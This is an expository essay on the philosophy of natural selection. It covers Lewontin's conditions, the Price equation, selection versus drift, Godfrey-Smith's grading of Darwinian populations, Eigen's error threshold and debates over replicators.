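# Paradigm and Marginal Darwinian Populations: Grading Selection Processes by How Darwinian They Are

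## The standard conditions for natural selection and where they fail

Natural selection is the process by which a population changes because its members differ, some reproduce more than others as a result, and their offspring inherit the differences. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed the idea in 1858, and Darwin used it to explain how species change and how organisms acquire complex, useful parts such as the eye. Biologists and philosophers have since applied it to molecules, immune cells, cultural practices and computer programs, but they often find it hard to tell whether these are cases of natural selection in the full sense or only resemble it. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that selection processes can be more or less Darwinian, depending on several features that vary by degree. In 2007 he had examined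 the older problem of stating briefly what natural selection requires, and the short statements then in use all turned out to have exceptions.

A *population* is a group of individuals, usually members of one species that live and breed together. A *trait* is any feature in which they might differ, such as height, and *variation* means that they do differ. *Inheritance* means that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, whatever the cause.

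*Fitness* has two uses. An organism's realized fitness is the number of offspring it actually has. In the other sense, fitness is a propensity, the average number of offspring that an organism of that kind would leave in those surroundings. In an example from Godfrey-Smith's *Evolution and Natural Selection* (2014), an organism with an even chance of leaving ten offspring or none has an expected fitness of five, though its realized fitness will be ten or zero. A *fitness landscape* is a map of how traits relate to fitness. Each point is a possible combination of traits, and its height is the fitness of an organism with that combination. *Drift* is change through accidents of survival and reproduction, as when a landslide happens to bury more tall plants than short ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*, even what drift is has become controversial.

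### Lewontin's three conditions

The best-known short statement comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Members of a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Members of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. The contribution that parents make to future generations correlates with the contribution their offspring make. In other words, fitness is heritable.

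These principles are very general. They do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural. They also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. Lewontin noted that two strains of bacteria growing in surplus broth undergo natural selection if they divide at different speeds. He thought the principles applied to prebiotic molecules and whole ecosystems as well as to organisms.

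Ten years later Lewontin revised the list, and *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) focuses mostly on the revised version. It has three conditions, which Lewontin called both necessary and sufficient. Members of a species vary. The variation is partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in remote generations. Because the required resemblance is comparative, the conditions can be met without replicators, which are entities that pass on their structure nearly intact.

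The earlier version requires offspring to inherit fitness, while the later one requires them to inherit the trait itself. An example shows why heritable fitness is not required. Suppose that tall plants leave three offspring each and short plants one, and that offspring copy their parents' height exactly. A population that starts half tall will be three-quarters tall in the next generation. If the weather then changes so that every plant in this second generation leaves the same number of offspring, a parent's reproductive success does not predict that of its offspring, so fitness is not heritable. The population has still evolved in height, which is heritable.

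### The Price equation

An exact account of change makes it easier to see where the 1980 version goes wrong. George Price published one in 1970. Give each parent a trait value Z, say its height, and a relative fitness w, which is its number of offspring divided by the average number in the population. Write Z′ for the average trait value among that parent's offspring, and ΔZ for the difference Z′ − Z. Then the change in the population's mean trait value from parents to offspring is:

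Δ(mean Z) = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Cov(w, Z), which biologists often call the selection term, is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive when parents with high Z tend to have more offspring than others, negative when they tend to have fewer, and zero when there is no overall tendency. E_w(ΔZ), the transmission term, is the average difference in Z between offspring and their own parents, weighting each parent by its fitness. It is zero if every parent's offspring match that parent on average.

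A parent with twice as many offspring counts twice as much in the next generation, so the new mean is the average of w × Z′ over all parents. That is the average of w × Z plus the average of w × ΔZ. Since relative fitness averages one, the average of w × Z is Cov(w, Z) plus the old mean of Z. Subtracting the old mean from this sum gives the Price equation. The equation holds so generally because the derivation requires no assumptions about genes or environments. However, it can't be used to forecast, because, as *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* (Okasha and Otsuka, 2020) points out, nobody can calculate the right-hand side before observing the change on the left.

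Forecasting a population's response to selection requires a measure of inheritance, usually heritability. Godfrey-Smith uses the regression version because it assumes nothing about genes. Heritability in this sense is the slope of the best-fitting straight line when the average trait value of each parent's offspring is plotted against the parent's own value, h = Cov(Z, Z′)/Var(Z). If the slope is one, an extra centimetre in a parent goes with an extra centimetre in its offspring, while if it is zero, the line predicts the same offspring value for every parent. Breeders use the breeder's equation, which multiplies heritability by the selection term, to predict how far a population will respond.

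The parent-offspring slope can also be negative, with larger parents having smaller offspring. Such a population would still respond to selection, but in the opposite direction from the one selected. Godfrey-Smith suggests that cultural inheritance may provide examples. Predictability between parent and offspring is therefore broader than resemblance, although most textbook statements treat the two as the same.

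### Fitness differences and heredity without change

If Lewontin's conditions are sufficient, a population with variation, a heritable trait and fitness differences must change. The philosopher Robert Brandon constructed one that does not. His trait was wealth. In Godfrey-Smith's adaptation of the figures there are twelve asexual parents, here in pairs:

| Parents | Z | Offspring per parent | Average Z of offspring |
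|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 7 and 8 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 9 and 10 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 11 and 12 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |

Parents 11 and 12 have no offspring, so their last entry is the value their offspring would have had. The richest four parents average one and a half offspring each and the poorest four average half an offspring, so wealth and fitness are positively correlated. Heritability is 0.74 (0.75 if the decimals are rounded from exact thirds). Yet the twelve offspring have the same distribution as their parents, with four at 2, four at 1.67 and four at 1.33, so the mean stays at 1.67.

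The Price equation shows that selection and transmission cancel out. The average of w × Z is 1.78, and subtracting the mean of 1.67 leaves a selection term of 0.11. Parents 3, 4, 7 and 8 each have one offspring that is a third of a unit poorer than its parent, and these four losses, averaged over twelve, give a transmission term of −0.11. The breeder's equation would have predicted a rise of about 0.08, because it relies on heritability, which measures only the slope of the regression line and not its height. Here the line is low enough that it predicts offspring about 0.11 below the average for a parent of average wealth.

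The conditions fail in a different way in a second population, which has three short parents (Z = 1) and three tall ones (Z = 2). Five of the six have a single offspring identical to themselves, while the sixth, who is tall, has four tall offspring and three short. Tall parents have three times as many offspring as short ones on average, and heritability across the six is about 0.86, yet the next generation is again half short and half tall. This happens because the parent with the most offspring passed on its height least reliably. Godfrey-Smith thinks it reasonable to respond by weighting heritability by fitness. That lowers the figure to 0.67, which is still well above zero. It also creates a problem in principle, because heritability was supposed to be an ingredient separate from fitness and now depends on it.

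Stabilizing selection, which favours intermediate values of a trait, shows that a population can have variation, a heritable trait and fitness differences without changing, even under ordinary genetic inheritance. Suppose plants with two different versions of a gene are of medium height, and medium plants leave the most offspring. Some of those offspring will be tall and some short, and the population can reach an equilibrium where height remains variable, heritable and linked to fitness, but its distribution stays the same. Lewontin's 1970 principles avoid this problem because they require fitness itself to be heritable and, as he observed, the fitness of parents and offspring is uncorrelated at such an equilibrium.

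It is less clear that a population at equilibrium should fall outside the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* argues that it would be odd for evolutionary theory to cover the population as it approaches equilibrium but not once it arrives, since the same equations with the same fitness values govern it throughout. Darwin used natural selection to explain how some plants keep two forms of flower. If the argument is right, Lewontin's conditions at most describe when selection causes change, and selection can also operate where nothing changes.

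### Culling and generation time

Suppose a population contains two types, A and B, and over some interval no individuals reproduce, but B individuals die at a higher rate because they are worse at fighting off disease. The share of A rises. Lewontin's 1980 version of the conditions excludes this case because it measures fitness by number of offspring. His 1970 version treats differences in survival as differences in fitness, but accepting culling as natural selection on that ground would make inheritance unnecessary, since the frequencies change before any offspring exist.

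Godfrey-Smith regards culling as a part of natural selection, not an instance of it, but he is less sure that the line between them can be sharp. In most species births and deaths overlap, so one generation never replaces another all at once, and waiting to count until the survivors reproduce would not make the line sharp. Clear cases of natural selection include reproduction and run over many typical lifetimes. The shorter a fragment of such a process is, the less it deserves the name, and he dismisses the question of the shortest qualifying fragment as empty.

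Time makes trouble in another way when types differ only in how fast they breed. Let every A individual split in two after one day and every B individual after two days. Each leaves exactly two offspring, so the 1980 version finds no fitness difference between them. But a population that begins with one of each has sixteen A's and four B's after four days. To put a number on the advantage, a modeller solves this equation for each type:

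1 = Σ λ^(−x) l(x) m(x)

The sum runs over ages x, where l(x) is the chance of living to age x, m(x) is the number of offspring at that age, and λ is the factor by which the type multiplies per day. For type A the equation reduces to 1 = 2/λ, so λ is 2. For type B it reduces to 1 = 2/λ², so λ is √2, or about 1.41.

The obvious repair is to replace numbers with rates throughout, as Lewontin had done in 1970, but calculating λ requires its own assumptions. Reproduction must be asexual, the schedules of survival and birth fixed, and the mix of ages stable, although selection itself tends to disturb that mix. In sexual populations, the types also produce one another. Brian Charlesworth concluded, in a standard work on populations of mixed age, that when such populations are sexual, no single number can serve as a genotype's fitness for every strength of selection. Godfrey-Smith therefore treats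 the 1980 version as an idealization. It is literally true of annual plants and many insects, whose generations do not overlap, but for most other organisms it describes only an imagined, simpler version of what happens.

### Accident and the causal test

Suppose individuals with high Z have more offspring by luck, and Z is heritable. The mean of Z then rises through drift, yet all of Lewontin's 1980 conditions hold and the selection term of the Price equation is positive. Hitchhiking gives a similar result. If a useful trait X tends to occur with a trait Z that has no effect on reproduction, the success of X will raise the mean of both, though only X will have evolved because of its effects.

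In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), the philosopher Samir Okasha proposed using probabilities to separate selection from drift. He splits each individual's actual number of offspring into the number expected for its kind in its environment and a deviation from that number. The covariance of Z with the expected numbers then measures selection, and its covariance with the deviations measures drift. Godfrey-Smith objects that an expected result can come about by accident. A deer expected to have four fawns because it is fast may have exactly four in a period when no predator happened to come near.

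Okasha's division also depends on what the theorist counts as expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a population in which one type has six offspring in warm years and four in cold years, the other type has the reverse, and warm and cold years are equally likely. A given year's change counts as selection if the theorist includes that year's weather when calculating expected offspring, and as drift otherwise. The Price equation allows either choice.

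Godfrey-Smith falls back on a causal test, under which a trait evolves by natural selection only if variation in that trait is partly responsible for differences in reproduction. Changes due only to luck or hitchhiking therefore do not count. He concedes that the test looks crude, because it considers only whether the trait played any causal role, and that the causal facts may be hard to discover. He accepts these drawbacks because the test expresses in general form something that the existing equations leave out.

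He is more guarded in his later chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*, where he finds it reasonable to be a little suspicious of the usual distinction, since the events people call accidental have ordinary physical causes too. The status of drift is still disputed. In *Two kinds of drift?* (2024), Jeler describes one camp that takes drift and selection to be separate processes and another that takes them to be two aspects of one process. The causal test is whether differences in Z helped to produce the differences in reproduction. That question has an answer whichever camp is right, even if the luck consisted of many small causes unrelated to Z.

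### Okasha's rival condition

Okasha drew a second and more radical conclusion from the Price equation, namely that one condition should replace two of Lewontin's. He preferred this form of it:

Δ(mean Z) = Cov(w, Z′) + E(ΔZ)

The last term is now an average over parents that is not weighted by fitness, and the covariance is between a parent's fitness and the character of its offspring. For Okasha, the fundamental requirement is that this covariance, Cov(w, Z′), be nonzero. Lewontin requires, in effect, that fitness covary with the parents' trait and that the parents' trait covary with the offspring's. Because covariance is not transitive, both conditions can hold without fitness covarying with the offspring's trait. For example, tall parents may tend to have more offspring and taller offspring, but the tall parents who have many offspring may not be the ones whose offspring are tall.

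Godfrey-Smith accepts the mathematics and disputes the priority. The change can also be split three ways:

Δ(mean Z) = Cov(w, Z) + Cov(w, ΔZ) + E(ΔZ)

Here Cov(w, Z) concerns fitness differences, Cov(w, ΔZ) mixes fitness differences with inheritance, and E(ΔZ) concerns inheritance. Adding the mixed term to E(ΔZ) gives the usual Price equation, while adding it to Cov(w, Z) gives Okasha's. For the population of six parents, the three terms are 0.25, −0.18 and −0.07, in that order. Selection therefore contributes 0.25 in the usual equation and 0.07 in Okasha's, though the total is zero in both. In Brandon's population the mixed term is zero, so selection contributes 0.11 in both equations. Godfrey-Smith sees no principled reason to prefer either way of assigning the mixed term.

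His other reply, a counterexample, is stronger. Suppose all the parents have the same value of Z, but those with more offspring happen to have offspring with higher values of Z. Cov(w, Z′) is then positive, even though there were no differences in Z among the parents for selection to favour. The causal test can't be applied here because Okasha's condition leaves out the parents' trait.

Okasha concedes much of this in later work with Jun Otsuka. They ask how much less the population would have changed without selection, all else being equal, and their answer is Cov(w, Z′). The same question about biased transmission gives E_w(ΔZ). Both quantities contain the mixed term, so they sum to the total change only when that term is zero. The equation is causally neutral by itself, so both quantities also depend on a causal model that the theorist must supply, such as one in which fitness has no effect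 on the trait. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, calls their counterfactual account ill-warranted and would base the causal reading on partial derivatives instead.

### A summary and a recipe

Godfrey-Smith traces the trouble with the short statements to an attempt both to identify which processes are natural selection and to give a recipe for change, a set of conditions that will produce it. He compares the difference to that between being pregnant and becoming pregnant. A recipe simple enough to be predictive has to idealize and so misses cases, while a statement broad enough to cover every case cannot guarantee change. The biologist John Endler came close to the broad kind in 1986 when he listed mating ability, fertility and survival as forms of fitness difference, but he did not say how they combine, and an advantage in one may cancel a disadvantage in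 another.

Godfrey-Smith summarizes evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation among its members, where the variation causes different rates of reproduction and offspring inherit it. The summary explains the source of a change that has occurred, so Brandon's unchanging population is not a counterexample. It requires variation to cause the reproductive differences, which excludes luck and hitchhiking. Because it refers to rates of reproduction, it also includes the fast-dividing type.

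His recipe is narrower. It applies to a trait Z in a population with discrete generations, and it requires that Z varies, that Z covaries with number of offspring partly because Z affects that number, and that the variation is heritable with no directional bias in inheritance. Brandon's population doesn't meet the third requirement because its inheritance is directionally biased. Stabilizing selection doesn't meet the covariance requirement. The recipe doesn't cover the types that differ in generation time, because it assumes discrete generations.

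Under the summary, differences in survival count only if they lead to differences in reproduction, which excludes culling. Godfrey-Smith presents this exclusion as a decision about how far to extend a category with an admitted grey area, and he warns against drawing its borders too sharply.

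## Minimal, paradigm and marginal Darwinian populations

In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith classified populations instead of drawing a single boundary around natural selection. His basic term is *Darwinian population*, a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. Its members, called *Darwinian individuals*, may be organisms, cells or the chromosomes within a cell.

A *minimal* Darwinian population clearly has inherited variation that affects reproduction, regardless of what its evolution can produce. A *paradigm* population also has features that allow selection to build new and complex adaptations, such as eyes. Many minimal populations are far from being paradigms. A *marginal* case meets the minimal conditions only partly, or it is doubtful whether it meets them at all.

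Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) debated the scheme with Godfrey-Smith in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews with the same title as his book. The philosopher Kim Sterelny illustrated the gap between minimal and paradigm populations with the cells of a worker ant. These cells interact and divide, and daughter cells resemble their parent cells. Mutations during the body's growth also make the cells differ genetically, and some of these differences affect how well a cell reproduces. The cells are therefore clearly a Darwinian population, but they have very little potential for change, because a worker normally leaves no offspring and even the most successful line of cells ends when she dies.

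In marginal cases, it is unclear whether a population meets even the minimal conditions. When a wolf pack grows and splits, it may be unclear whether the pack has reproduced or only the wolves in it have. Sterelny thinks a graded scheme makes it unnecessary to fix the point at which packs start to count as reproducing. A population of packs could also change class over time. It might begin as a marginal case, become a clear but minimal one as packs grew more integrated and new packs came to resemble old ones, and end up as a paradigm case.

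Some writers call any population marginal if it is far from the paradigm cases. For instance, *Reconceptualising Evolution by Natural Selection* (Bourrat 2015) contrasts paradigmatic cases only with marginal ones. That usage would put the ant's cells in the same class as the wolf packs, although nobody doubts that cells reproduce.

### Five features and three axes

Godfrey-Smith compares populations on five main features. David Queller, an evolutionary biologist and another of the reviewers, describes the exercise as scoring each feature from zero to one:

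- **H**, fidelity of inheritance, is how reliably offspring resemble their parents.
- **V**, abundance of variation, is how much the members of the population differ.
- **C**, continuity of the fitness landscape, is how far small changes in traits bring only small changes in fitness.
- **S** is how far differences in reproduction depend on intrinsic differences, meaning differences in properties that a thing has regardless of the existence and arrangement of other things.
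- **α** (alpha), reproductive competition, is how far one member's reproduction reduces that of others.

Higher scores usually make a population more Darwinian, although H can be too high. A population with no variation or no inheritance fails the bare conditions, so V and H help to determine whether it is Darwinian at all. A population with low continuity, on a very uneven landscape, can still clearly meet all the bare conditions, but the unevenness limits what selection can build.

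Godfrey-Smith calls his list "obviously incomplete", and O'Connor (2012) notes in her review *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that he is agnostic about how many axes the space should have. In his review *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Burian (2010) counts at least eight, because he includes three that Godfrey-Smith uses to describe how collectives such as multicellular organisms reproduce.

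Five dimensions are too many to draw, so the book's main diagram is a cube with H, C and S as its axes. Godfrey-Smith asks readers to assume, in most cases, that everything in the cube scores high on the other two dimensions. Paradigm populations sit in the corner where H, C and S are all high.

The evolution of the eye shows why a low score on any one axis weakens a selection process. Suppose some animals have a simple patch of light-sensitive cells, and in a few of them the patch sits in a shallow cup, which gives slightly better vision.

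If H is low, the offspring of these few often lack the cup. Errors in inheritance then undo improvements faster than selection can accumulate them, which is called an *error catastrophe*.

If C is low, a slightly deeper cup may leave an animal much worse off, even though a far better eye is only a few steps away. The population gets stuck with a poor eye because every route to a better one passes through forms that fail to reproduce. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger's model of eye evolution avoids this problem because, as Sterelny points out, it assumes that each small gain in visual resolution brings a small gain in fitness.

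If S is low, better vision makes little difference to who reproduces. Reproduction depends mostly on circumstances such as where lightning strikes, so the population drifts.

Burian expects extreme drift where H is high but C and S are low. If inheritance also fails, he expects unpredictable change and a population that cannot sustain itself. Bourrat objects to treating low continuity as a sign of drift. He argues that the process is still selection if small intrinsic differences between organisms cause large differences in reproduction, even though it is unlikely to produce anything like an eye with a lens. He therefore separates whether selection is occurring from whether it can build complex adaptations, a distinction on which the division between minimal and paradigm populations also depends.

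Godfrey-Smith intends the space as a heuristic device. He does not expect anyone to plot real populations precisely and would accept scores as coarse as high and low.

### Origin and distribution explanations

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two kinds of explanation that use natural selection. A *distribution explanation* takes a set of variants for granted and explains why some are common while others are rare or have disappeared. An *origin explanation* explains why a population contains any individuals of a certain kind at all, regardless of how many. For example, an origin explanation of the eye has to explain only why there are any animals with eyes.

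Almost everyone agrees that selection helps to explain distributions, but its role in explaining origins is less obvious. The early geneticist Hugo de Vries, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, called selection "only a sieve". A sieve sorts only what is already there, so on this view mutation explains where new variants come from, and selection explains which of them become common.

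Godfrey-Smith answers in the book that selection can reshape a population so that the ordinary sources of variation become more likely to produce a given variant. Suppose a better eye requires two mutations, and the second occurs in one birth in a million. If ten animals born in each generation carry the first mutation, an animal with both should appear about once in 100,000 generations. But suppose the first mutation is useful by itself, and selection spreads it to every animal in a population with a million births per generation. An animal with both should then appear about once per generation. Selection greatly increased the number of births in which the second mutation would complete the better eye, though it did not cause that mutation.

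A complex organ requires many such steps in succession, which is why the paradigm class matters for origin explanations. Offspring must inherit each improvement reliably enough for it to last until the next one arrives. Intermediate forms must do well enough to spread, and must do so because of the trait itself. The population also needs a continuing supply of new variants. Competition helps because carriers of an improvement then displace other members instead of multiplying alongside them. Selection can change frequencies in a minimal population that lacks some of these features, but it is unlikely to produce a long series of improvements there.

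In an extreme case, Queller proposes that each variable site in DNA, often a single nucleotide, has its own Darwinian population, made up of the copies of that site carried by different organisms. Godfrey-Smith replies that a nucleotide comes in only four kinds. Selection can make one kind more common than another, but once all four are present, no new kind can arise. Selection at a single site can therefore explain how common each kind is, but explaining the origin of eyes requires a population with larger members, such as organisms, whose traits combine the contributions of many sites.

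A separate dispute concerns whether selection can explain why a particular organism has the traits it has. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* describes the view that it cannot. That view still allows selection to explain the origin and distribution of types of trait in a population, so it is compatible with origin explanations in Godfrey-Smith's sense.

### The case for grading

The philosopher Daniel Dennett welcomes the scheme because it does not assign Darwinism an essence, a set of necessary and sufficient conditions that every genuine case must satisfy. He argues that evolutionary theory should make people suspicious of essences. Therapsids, the extinct animals that connect early reptiles to mammals, were as real as the groups on either side of them. Similarly, he thinks that which Darwinian features viruses share with bacteria and with us matters more than whether viruses are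 alive.

Much of the support for this argument comes from the origin of life. Before anything reproduced reliably, some chemical networks may have lasted longer or grown faster than others, and Dennett thinks such half-Darwinian processes almost certainly prepared the way for paradigm ones. If so, there was a series of intermediate stages, and a definition limited to paradigm cases would exclude the processes that explain how those cases began.

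However, an argument for grading does not determine which features to grade. Dennett notices that defenders of replicators could argue as Godfrey-Smith does. They could concede that evolution sometimes occurs without replicators and classify such cases as marginal, with a replication score near zero. Exceptions to a definition therefore do not show that the feature it names should be left out of the grading.

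Sterelny reads the book as partly a theory of *evolvability*, the potential of a population for rich evolutionary change, although Godfrey-Smith does not use the term. On this reading, a feature belongs on the list if it helps explain why some populations have produced great variety and complexity while others have not. Most theories of evolvability focus on how individual organisms develop. Sterelny thinks Godfrey-Smith is right to begin with populations, because evolvability is a property of populations and lineages even when it depends on the traits of individuals.

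Evolvability can also fall. When single-celled organisms evolved into the parts of larger bodies, populations of bodies became able to evolve in new ways, but the cells within each body lost much of their potential to evolve independently. Godfrey-Smith calls such a loss *de-Darwinization*, and it appears in the diagram as movement away from the paradigm corner.

### Whether the link to adaptation is true by definition

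Sterelny defines paradigm populations as those with the additional characteristics that make the evolution of diversity and complexity possible. This reading opens the scheme to a charge of circularity. If "paradigm" just means "able to produce complex adaptations", then it is trivially true that paradigm populations can produce them, and classifying a population as paradigm would not explain why it did.

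The best reply is that a population's position in the space does not depend on what it later produces. Researchers estimate H by comparing offspring with their parents, C by comparing the fitness of individuals with similar traits, and S by finding out why some individuals reproduced more than others. They can do all of this in a population that has never evolved anything complex. Godfrey-Smith chose the axes because he expected them to matter for adaptation, but that does not make the scores depend on adaptation. Similarly, doctors measure blood pressure because they think high pressure contributes to strokes, but the reading does not depend on whether the patient has had one. Even if the word "paradigm" refers to an outcome, the claim that populations capable of that outcome score high on these axes could still be false.

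High scores also don't logically guarantee adaptation. A fitness landscape with one low hill can be perfectly smooth, but a population at the top cannot climb any higher, so it may produce nothing new even with faithful inheritance and plenty of variation. At most, high scores could establish that a population has the capacity for complex adaptation where the landscape offers a route to it.

Sterelny argues that the link also fails in the other direction, because complex adaptations have arisen outside paradigm populations. Bullhorn acacia trees grow structures that house and feed ants, and the ants protect the trees from animals that would eat them. Each tree and its ants look like a single adapted unit, but these units do not have offspring in any clear sense, since the trees and ants reproduce separately and one ant colony may replace another in the same tree. A population of such units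 would therefore be marginal at best. Sterelny concludes that selection is not always less powerful in marginal populations and that the distinction between minimal and paradigm populations only partly serves its purpose.

In his reply, Godfrey-Smith agrees that the partnership is adapted but denies that selection among partnerships produced it. The ants and the acacias evolved in separate Darwinian populations, and each was part of the other's environment. He calls this a *co-evolutionary* origin explanation, as opposed to a *direct* one, in which new kinds of individual arise within a single population. The reply works well for the acacias because each trait belongs either to the ants or to the trees. But it weakens the original claim by allowing a complex adaptation to come from several paradigm populations together, and the adapted thing to belong to none of them.

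Sterelny's other examples include beavers, whose fitness depended partly on the quality of their lodges and dams. Living in a good lodge is not an intrinsic property of a beaver, so he cites them as evidence that selection can build elaborate adaptations without a high S. If the link between high scores and adaptation were true by definition, neither this example nor the acacias could count against it.

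The account could still become circular because its list of axes is open-ended. If a population scored high on all five axes but could not produce complex adaptations even on a favourable landscape, a defender might add a sixth axis and give the population a low score on it. This would avoid circularity only if the new axis were defined without mentioning adaptation and also helped explain why other populations succeed or fail.

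## Fidelity of inheritance and the supply of variation

Natural selection requires some inheritance and some variation, but how much of each it needs depends on whether it only has to change a population or has to build something complex in it. Fidelity of inheritance (H) and abundance of variation (V) partly conflict, since more exact copying produces fewer new variants.

### Absolute and comparative resemblance

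Absolute fidelity is how closely offspring match their parents. Selection needs only comparative resemblance, meaning that offspring match their parents better than they match others in the parents' generation.

If offspring match their parents at 99% of the sites in their genomes, but any two members of the population also match at 99% of sites, then offspring resemble their parents no more than they resemble other members, and there is no inheritance in the relevant sense. In another population, unrelated individuals match at only 60% of sites and offspring match their parents at 70%. The copying is much less accurate, but offspring resemble their own parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, so selection can change the population. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith concludes that any absolute degree of resemblance short of 100% is enough in some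 populations and too little in others.

It is hard to give a whole population a single score for H. O'Connor points out that offspring may inherit some traits more reliably than others, and it isn't obvious whether to average across traits or report the highest and lowest values. Sex makes this harder, because a trait can disappear in one generation and return in a later one, or offspring can show a blend of both parents. Regression heritability does not solve the problem, because the slope is one both when every copy is exact and when offspring scatter widely around their parents' heights but match them on average.

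### Using up variation

V can refer to the differences a population has now or to the rate at which new ones arise. A population can have plenty of existing variation but no supply of new variation. For example, in a population of 100 types of asexual organism that all copy themselves perfectly, the fittest type gradually replaces the other 99. Evolution then stops, because no offspring ever differs from its parent. H can therefore be too high, a point Queller repeats from Godfrey-Smith in the exchange between Dennett and colleagues.

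Sexual reproduction delays the point at which variation runs out. If organisms differ at twenty sites, with two variants at each, there are 2^20 possible combinations, or about a million. A population of 1,000 can contain at most 1,000 of them at once, so mixing the parents' genes can keep producing new combinations without any copying errors. But as selection spreads the better variant at each site, the differences at that site disappear. Queller treats each variable site as having its own Darwinian population, and accepts the odd consequence that a site where all the organisms are identical does not have a good Darwinian population but may gain one as soon as a mutation occurs.

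The number of possible variants matters too. In *The Replicator in Retrospect*, Godfrey-Smith (2000) discusses the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's distinction between replicators with a limited range of forms and those with an indefinitely large range. They thought that continuing, creative evolution required an indefinitely large range. Even if a molecule with only two forms copied itself perfectly, selection could produce no further change once the better form had replaced the other.

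A large population can combine high fidelity with a good supply of variation. If one copy in a thousand contains an error, 99.9% of offspring are exact copies, yet a million births produce about a thousand mutants.

### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that there is also a limit to how inaccurate copying can be. He was interested in early life, when molecules may have copied themselves without the machinery that corrects errors in modern cells.

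Take a molecule that is a sequence of L sites, and let q be the chance of copying any one site correctly. If errors at different sites are independent, the chance that a whole copy is correct is q^L. Suppose that the fittest sequence makes σ copies for every copy that any other sequence makes, with σ greater than one, and that copies replace their parents in each generation. If p is the fittest sequence's share of the population, and errors almost never turn another sequence into it, its share in the next generation is:

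p′ = σq^L p / (σp + 1 − p)

The numerator counts the correct copies of the fittest sequence, and the denominator counts all copies of all sequences. The denominator is greater than one whenever the fittest sequence is present. If σq^L is one or less, the sequence's share therefore falls in every generation until it is lost. If σq^L is greater than one, the share rises whenever the sequence is rare, because the denominator is then close to one. The condition for persistence is therefore:

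σq^L > 1

Suppose σ is 10 and q is 0.999, so the fittest sequence copies itself ten times as fast as the others and each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. For a sequence of 1,000 sites, q^L is 0.37 and σq^L is 3.7, so the sequence persists and settles at about 30% of the population. For a sequence of 3,000 sites, q^L is 0.05 and σq^L is 0.5. Even if the whole population began with this sequence, its share would be 5% after one generation and less than 2% after two, and would then roughly halve each generation.

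The greatest length that selection can maintain is ln σ divided by −ln q, which is about 2,300 sites in this example. Increasing the advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles that limit, to about 4,600. Reducing the error rate to one in 10,000 increases it tenfold, to about 23,000. More accurate copying therefore raises the limit on complexity much more than stronger selection does.

The population that loses its 3,000-site sequence still meets the minimal conditions. Its sequences vary, the fittest reproduces ten times as fast as the rest, and offspring of the fittest are far more likely than other offspring to have that sequence. The sequence is lost because absolute fidelity is too low, even though comparative resemblance is present. In the Price equation, the fittest sequence can be counted as 1 and every other sequence as 0. When the fittest sequence's share is 1%, the selection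 term is about +0.082 and the transmission term about −0.087, so the share falls despite strong selection. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank groups Eigen's threshold with the more familiar balance between mutation and selection.

Eigen's condition is strict partly because this simple version treats every error as equally damaging. If half of all errors had no effect on fitness, the rate of harmful errors would halve and the maximum sequence length would roughly double. Selection would then preserve a family of equivalent sequences, however, instead of a single one. For adaptation, fidelity therefore means how reliably offspring inherit whatever affects fitness, which may differ from the proportion of sites they share with their parents.

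### Whether selection needs replicators

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins gave copying a more central place in evolution by arguing that the units of selection must be replicators, things such as genes that pass on their structure nearly intact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he chose "replicator" as a broader word than "gene" because other things might also play the role. He did not think sexual organisms could be replicators, because each is a temporary combination of genes that will never recur.

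Sterelny sets out the argument from complexity, which he finds especially in Dawkins's *Climbing Mount Improbable* (1996). It runs as follows:

1. Complex adaptations come from accumulating small improvements, because a large undirected change is almost certain to be harmful.
2. Small improvements accumulate only if offspring inherit them with high fidelity.
3. Only replication, in which a structure serves as a template for its copies, can provide such high fidelity.
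4. Complex adaptations therefore require replication.

Defenders of replicators have sometimes claimed that all evolution by natural selection requires them. Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is a population in which no two individuals are ever exactly the same height. No parent passes on its exact height, but height can still evolve if taller parents have more offspring and offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others. Bourrat (2019), in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection Without Perfect Inheritance?*, gives a small example in which a parent of height 2 has two offspring and a parent of height 4 has four. Each of the six offspring differs in height from its parent and siblings, and mean height rises from 3 to 3.38.

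Dennett suspects that the counterexample works only because it leaves out the mechanism. Faithful copying of genes might cause the loose resemblance between organisms, so he asks for a mechanism that clearly has no replicator. Godfrey-Smith had already imagined an organism whose genes direct the production of proteins and then break down. Before reproducing, it rebuilds its genes from the proteins, so no unbroken chain of DNA copies connects parent and offspring.

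Even this organism may well have replicators. *The Replicator in Retrospect* defines Y as a replicate of X if the two are similar and X helped to produce Y in a way that was responsible for the similarity. Godfrey-Smith allowed the causal link to be indirect, so the rebuilt genes count as replicates of the original genes, and the proteins as replicates of the previous generation's proteins. Replicators are absent only when the causes of resemblance are so dispersed that no particular structure, or lineage of structures, is responsible for it. Such inheritance is conceivable, which is enough to answer the claim that selection in principle requires replicators.

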